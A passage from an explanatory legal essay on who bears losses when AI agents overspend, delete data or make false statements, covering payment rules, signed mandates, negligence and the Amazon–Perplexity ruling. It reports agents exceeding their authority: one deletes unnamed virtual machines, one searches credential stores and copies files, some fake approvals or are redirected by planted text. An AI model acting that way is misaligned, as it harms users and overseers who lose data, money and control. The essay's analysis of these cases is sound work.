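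Still, the attorney's proposal covers only software that *exceeds its instructions*, and it seems right when the user has set express limits. It is also compatible with much of what the banks want, since Ana's bank could refuse to reimburse her and the provider could still owe her $460. The practical objection is that the money would be hard to collect. Few people will sue a software company over one plane ticket, whereas a bank dispute takes a phone call or a letter.

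Regulation E may already apply to some providers. Under section 1005.14, a company takes on most of a bank's duties under the regulation if it gives a consumer a means of paying from her bank account but neither holds the account nor has an agreement with her bank about that access. A provider with its own wallet could fall into this category and would then have to investigate Ana's complaint and refund unauthorized transfers. But the definition of "unauthorized" would be the same, so Ana would still bear the loss if the agent overspent on a card she willingly connected.

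### Signed mandates

Much of this trouble comes from the fact that the bank sees only the payment, and the provider has the instruction. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to connect them with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user allowed. In the version Google announced in September 2025, a purchase made while Ana is away works roughly like this:

1. Ana asks for a refundable return flight to Lisbon for at most $400. The software turns her sentence into a structured record with the price limit, the refund requirement and an expiry date, along with the agent's restatement of what she wants.
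2. A trusted screen shows her the record. She signs it with a cryptographic key on her phone, which she unlocks with her fingerprint. This is the intent mandate.
3. The agent shops and shows the mandate to the airline, which returns a signed offer stating the flight, price and terms. The airline can also insist that Ana confirm the purchase herself.
4. The agent adds a payment mandate, which links the purchase to the earlier records and tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and that Ana wasn't present.
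5. The payment goes through if the checks succeed, and the records remain available for a dispute.

If Ana is present, she signs the airline's exact offer in step 3 instead of a set of limits in step 2.

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, one private and one public. The phone computes a short fingerprint of the record, called a hash, and uses Ana's private key to produce a signature from it. Anyone with her public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the record. If somebody changes "400" to "460" in the record, the hash changes and the check fails.

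The bank can later verify that this record was signed with Ana's key and hasn't been altered since. It can also compare the order with her limits. The order of 460 exceeds her limit of 400, so the purchase doesn't fit the mandate, and no one has to interpret her original sentence to see that.

This would improve her position against the airline, because apparent authority doesn't extend past a limit the merchant has seen. A credit card charge would then look unauthorized.

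On a debit card the effect is less certain. The official comment protects Ana only after she has notified the bank that transfers *by that person* are no longer authorized. A mandate with a $400 limit instead shows the bank that some of the agent's transfers are authorized and others aren't. A court could treat it as notice that transfers above $400 are unauthorized. It could also hold that the rule does not recognize partial notice, since the comment was written for exactly the case of a cousin with a spending limit.

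A signature can't establish that Ana understood what she signed, any more than a click can. Suppose the software drops the word "refundable" in step 1, and she signs the record after only a glance. Every check then succeeds, and the mandate, with its cryptographic proof that she signed, becomes good evidence against her.

A signature also can't prove that the agent chose well, understood its user's preferences or was free of outside incentives. Wagman imagines an agent that gets a $5,000 budget for a family vacation, then books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Each payment is within the budget, and each merchant delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman wants mandates to record priorities and conditions too, such as a rule never to buy anything non-refundable without asking. That would have helped Ana a good deal, though not with preferences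 she didn't think to write down.

Records of a purchase can also be disconnected from each other. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has a valid order, the provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but none links the charge to the task. The agent may be using an access token (a digital pass to the user's account) that she approved weeks earlier and that permits checkout regardless of her latest instruction.

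Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the Senate in July 2026. The bill would require certain user agents to keep real-time records of their actions and would direct a federal standards agency to work on ways to verify delegated authority. According to Fortune, it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the provider, the retailer and the payment service, which is needed in the shirt dispute.

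### The card networks' schemes

According to Goodwin, Visa requires a provider that lets users order through AI agents to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep detailed records. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token assigned to a particular agent, so the bank can recognize the agent and block it without canceling the card.

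Such rules should prevent some bad purchases and make others easier to prove, but they don't amount to insurance. Goodwin explains that a provider that follows them will probably avoid network fines, but users can still sue it for exceeding their authority. The networks' "zero liability" policies generally spare cardholders the $50 that federal law would let a bank charge them. These policies cover only unauthorized transactions, so they would help Ana only if her purchase were found to be unauthorized.

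OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, avoids part of the problem by having a person approve each purchase. According to Wagman, its terms leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve existing card dispute rights. An agent working through it shouldn't be able to buy the $460 ticket without Ana's approval, but it can still ask for that approval, and she can give it without reading the request.

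### Who bears the $460 in each version

The table assumes Ana gave the provider her card details, complained within two business days of discovering the purchase and hasn't used the ticket. It also assumes the airline never saw her $400 limit. It leaves out any claim she has against the provider, which could shift the loss again. No court has applied these rules to an AI agent, so even the firmer answers are predictions.

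| Why the agent bought the ticket | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| It overreached. | Ana bears the $460, because someone she gave access to exceeded her instructions. | **Unsettled.** Probably Ana, through apparent authority. The airline bears it if she can show that she never accepted the ticket. |
| An outsider's planted text redirected it. | **Unsettled.** Ana bears $460 if she or the provider initiated the payment. If the outsider did, and the ticket is no benefit to her, she bears at most $50 and the bank the rest. | **Unsettled.** Ana bears $460 if apparent authority covers the purchase. Otherwise she bears at most $50, and the issuer will usually try to recover the rest from the airline. |
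| It misread correct fare rules. | Ana bears the $460. | Probably Ana, because the airline delivered what it had offered. |
| The airline offered a $390 refundable fare, then charged $460 for a non-refundable one. | The airline owes her the extra $70 and the refund terms. **Unsettled** whether her bank must correct the $70 as an incorrect transfer. | The airline, because it didn't deliver the ticket as agreed. |
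| Ana clicked "approve" without reading. | Ana bears the $460. | Ana bears the $460. |
| It recorded an approval she never gave. | Probably Ana, since the comment makes no exception for an agent that lies about its authority. | **Unsettled.** Probably Ana, because the card and the ordinary purchase created apparent authority without the false approval. |

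## Liability for other unauthorized actions

When an agent deletes files, publishes a secret or tells someone something false, there is usually no charge to reverse, so the payment rules don't help. The injured person needs a claim in contract or tort, the law of civil wrongs such as carelessness.

### Three machines the user didn't name

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's models, describes a deletion inside OpenAI. A user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. When the agent couldn't find those names where it looked, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking, killed the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of project files. It stopped after the user objected, and acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

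The agent clearly lacked authority. The user had named three machines, and an assistant who couldn't find them would have had good reason to ask.

The user, the employer and the provider were all part of OpenAI, so OpenAI bore any loss. Suppose instead that the user is Ben, a programmer at a small web design company that subscribes to the agent. Machine 6 held work that will cost $20,000 to redo. It also ran a client's online shop, which loses $15,000 in profits while the shop is down.

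Ben will probably pay nothing, because employers seldom recover the cost of an ordinary mistake from an employee. The client's easiest claim is against Ben's company, which had promised to keep the shop running. Breach of contract doesn't usually require carelessness, so the client needn't prove that anyone supervised the agent badly. The company's terms may limit what it owes. If they don't, the company loses $35,000 and will try to recover it from the provider.

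### The contract with the provider

The company's contract with the provider probably contains few promises and caps the damages. OpenAI's terms for US consumers in 2025 disclaimed liability for indirect losses, including lost data. They also capped OpenAI's total liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. For a user who had paid $20 a month for all twelve months, the cap was $240. Business agreements often use a similar cap based on fees.

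Courts generally enforce such caps between businesses, with exceptions such as California Civil Code Section 1668, which voids terms that excuse a party's own fraud or willful injury. But releasing a model that sometimes deletes the wrong thing looks like carelessness at worst.

The client never agreed to the cap, so it can sue the provider in tort without being bound by it. That may not help Ben's company, because its contract may require it to cover other people's claims against the provider, as the terms of the early agent devices did. If so, the provider can recover the client's $15,000 from the company.

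### Negligence

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* restates California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. A plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

The system card would be useful evidence for both sides. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol goes beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. This is partly because it tends to treat actions as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited them. OpenAI classes deleting cloud data without approval as behavior "that a reasonable user would likely not anticipate". A provider that has published this can hardly say it didn't foresee the deletion. But OpenAI also advises users in the card to supervise the agent on long coding tasks,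 and the provider could blame a company that failed to do so.

Similar arguments arise from deletions outside OpenAI. In July 2026, the company investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had erased users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that most cases involved users who had given the agent full access to their computers without automated review or a sandbox, a barrier that limits what a program can reach. He said the model had tried to use the setting that identifies the user's home folder to define a temporary folder, and had deleted the home folder by mistake.

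One user who complained about deletions had knowingly chosen full access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. But The Decoder reports that OpenAI said such deletions shouldn't happen even in that mode, and that it was adding safeguards. Splitting the responsibility seems fair, because someone who grants full access accepts a larger risk of error but hasn't asked the agent to erase everything. If a court held the user responsible for 40% of a $5,000 loss, she would have a claim for $3,000, which the provider's liability cap might reduce to $240.

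Another obstacle for Ben's company and its client is that US courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Even a clearly careless provider could therefore owe nothing in negligence. The shop's lost profits look purely financial. The deleted work is a harder case because courts haven't settled whether data counts as property for this purpose.

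### Product liability

In principle, the maker of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful, although many US courts judge a product's design by whether a safer design was reasonable. American law hasn't settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product and let claims about its design proceed. Product liability also has its own version of the rule against recovering purely financial losses.

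The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly covers software, including AI systems, and treats the destruction or corruption of data as damage. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. Courts can order a provider to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A provider can't exclude this liability in its terms, or reduce it because an outsider, such as someone who planted text, also contributed to the harm.

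None of this helps Ben's company or its client, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. The directive would help Ana if an agent erased her family photographs, provided she couldn't restore them from a backup at no cost. But an agent released in July 2026 would fall under the older rules, unless a later update changed it substantially. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

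### Statutes that bar blaming the machine

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not assert as a defense that it autonomously caused the harm. The company therefore could not defend itself by arguing that nobody there chose machine 6 and that the model did so on its own. The rule is now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, and its wording is the same in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, current as of January 1, 2026.

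The statute creates no new claim, so the client still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. It applies to users as well as providers. If the client sues both, neither Ben's company nor the provider can avoid liability by blaming the model, but each can blame the other, because the statute still allows evidence of comparative fault.

It also preserves arguments about causation and foreseeability, which providers could use to revive much of the prohibited defense. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) observes that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers can't foresee. A provider could therefore argue that nobody could have predicted what the AI did, instead of arguing that the AI did it by itself. A court should ask whether this *kind* of harm was foreseeable. Under that test, it would be enough that the provider could have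 predicted that the agent might delete something the user hadn't named, even if nobody could have predicted that it would pick machine 6.

### Published secrets and false statements

In another incident in the system card, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running. When the job couldn't read its cloud files, the agent, without the user's authorization, searched hidden stores of login credentials on the local computer and copied three files from them to another machine.

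If the agent publicly posted those credentials or other confidential files and they belonged to a client, the client's best claim would normally be under a confidentiality agreement, because the client wouldn't have to prove carelessness. A trade-secret claim may be harder because the client generally must show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that it had no right to disclose the secret. A company that didn't see what its agent was doing could deny this. AB 316 might not prevent that denial, which concerns the company's knowledge rather than the agent's autonomy. A court order also couldn't restore secrecy once the information was published.

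The Air Canada chatbot case is the usual authority on false statements. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy tickets at full price and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page that excluded such requests after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied, but didn't get the reduction.

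In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt reasonable care and failed to take it, which caused him loss when he reasonably relied on what its chatbot told him. Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of it against another. Rivers awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

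This narrow ruling comes from British Columbia's small-claims tribunal and binds no court. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but didn't explain what reasonable care would have been. In a message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analyzed the problem only superficially.

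*Moffatt* also concerns a business's own chatbot on its own website. Suppose Ana's agent sells her used car and falsely tells the buyer that it has never been in an accident. Unlike such a business, Ana doesn't present an official source of information to the public, and she may have taken reasonable care. But contract law commonly lets a buyer cancel a sale over an important false statement even if the seller made it innocently, so the buyer may not need to rely on *Moffatt*.

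### Entering a platform that has refused

Even with Ana's permission, her agent may also need someone else's. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit considered a company that used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. The court compared the company to someone who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but has been banned from the bank for bringing in a shotgun. He needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's to get to the box.

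Amazon told Perplexity something similar about Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The trial court granted the March 2026 injunction mentioned earlier.

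The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on August 4. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, looked at which computer communicated with which:

1. Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon.
2. The agent takes screenshots of the pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site, without contacting Amazon directly.

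The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. The agent is a tool, not a person, and Perplexity's servers hadn't accessed Amazon's, so it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the agent's help. Since the law is mainly a criminal statute, the court resolved doubts against liability. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers guilty of helping with a crime.

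The court ruled on who had entered, not on whether the entry was authorized, so it never decided that a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. It left tort claims open and limited its ruling to the facts before it. An agent that browses from its provider's own servers, for example, would present different facts. The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

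Perplexity won by arguing that the agent is the user's tool, but if the customer is the one entering Amazon's site, she may also be the one breaking its terms. She probably wouldn't be committing a crime, but she could lose her account.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint of September 21, which alleges that data from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what the company told the appeals court. If Amazon proves that the facts were materially different from what Perplexity told the court, the August ruling may not protect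 Perplexity for long.

Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, that week. Users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

A user can therefore authorize an agent to do on a platform only what the platform lets her do there. She can tell an agent to shop for her on Amazon, but she can't give Amazon's consent for the agent to do so.

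### Who should bear the loss?

The case for holding the user liable begins with her choice to use an agent and the benefit she gets from it. She also knows what the agent can access and how much the files matter, whereas the provider can't tell a folder of scrap from the only copy of a client's shop. If users bore these losses, they would make backups and think harder before granting full access. Ayres and Balkin's risk theory partly supports this view.

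This argument is much less convincing when the user has done what they could. Ben named three machines, and he couldn't have inspected or retrained the model.

The provider can do both. It also has data on failure rates and can spread losses over millions of subscriptions. OpenAI reports in its card that it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting users' work without the extra cautionary prompts it had used for earlier models. No customer made this tradeoff between caution and independence. But full provider liability would make careful subscribers cover the losses of those who grant full access and keep no backups. It could also lead providers to withdraw useful features.

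A third approach is Wagman's test, which puts each loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

cost of precaution < reduction in probability of loss × size of loss

Suppose, with invented figures, that Ben's company has a 2% chance each year of a wrongful deletion costing $20,000, for an expected annual loss of $400. A backup costing $200 a year would prevent nearly all of that loss, so it is worth buying. But the provider could make the agent stop whenever it can't find a machine the user named. If that costs $100,000 a year across a million users, or ten cents each, and prevents 90% of the deletions, the company's expected loss falls to $40 a year and the backup is no longer worth buying for this risk alone.

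On these figures, the provider should bear the loss. The answer changes if the user switched the check off, or if her instruction could reasonably have covered what the agent deleted. The test's weakness is that courts rarely have such figures, and each side will say the other's precaution would have cost little.

The most practical rule is to let an injured outsider like the client recover first from the business that used the agent, since the outsider can at least identify that business. The business and the provider can then divide the loss between them. When an agent crosses an express limit, the provider should bear most of that loss because it can take precautions most cheaply, and a $240 cap on its liability gives it almost no financial reason to take them.

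### McCormack and Hoffman's case for new arrangements

Lawsuits are a slow and expensive way to settle who is liable, especially for small losses. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarizes a 2026 paper by Bridget McCormack, the association's president and a former chief justice of Michigan, and David Hoffman, a contracts scholar. They argue that the market probably won't produce the legal arrangements that agent transactions need, and that without them, courts and regulators will apply doctrines designed for people, with costly and inconsistent results. They want the companies building agent commerce and the institutions that support it to create these arrangements deliberately.

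Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) introduces an interview by listing some of the problems the interviewees have in mind. One software error can recur across thousands or millions of transactions and lead to class actions. The parties may be unable to prove what an agent agreed to. Some payment systems, such as those using stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), may not allow mistaken payments to be reversed.

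One proposed piece of this infrastructure is the American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol, which links a payment to a verifiable record of the legal terms that applied to it. The association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* acknowledges that the protocol doesn't solve model mistakes or questions about an agent's authority. The protocol could show which refund terms applied to Ana's ticket, but not whether she had allowed her agent to accept them.

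McCormack's organization sells arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces a court, so it would benefit from the arrangements she recommends. Those arrangements could still be good, since a cheap procedure based on reliable records would suit a dispute over a $460 ticket or a folder of lost photographs far better than a lawsuit.

Arbitration is less suitable for many of the other harms. Ben's client never agreed to arbitrate with the provider, and a stranger whom an agent defames wouldn't have agreed either. Arbitration clauses also often forbid class actions, which may be the only practical way to pursue a fault that costs each of a million users $30. And if an agent accepts an arbitration clause while clicking through a checkout, the arbitrator's power to decide the dispute may depend on whether the user authorized that click.
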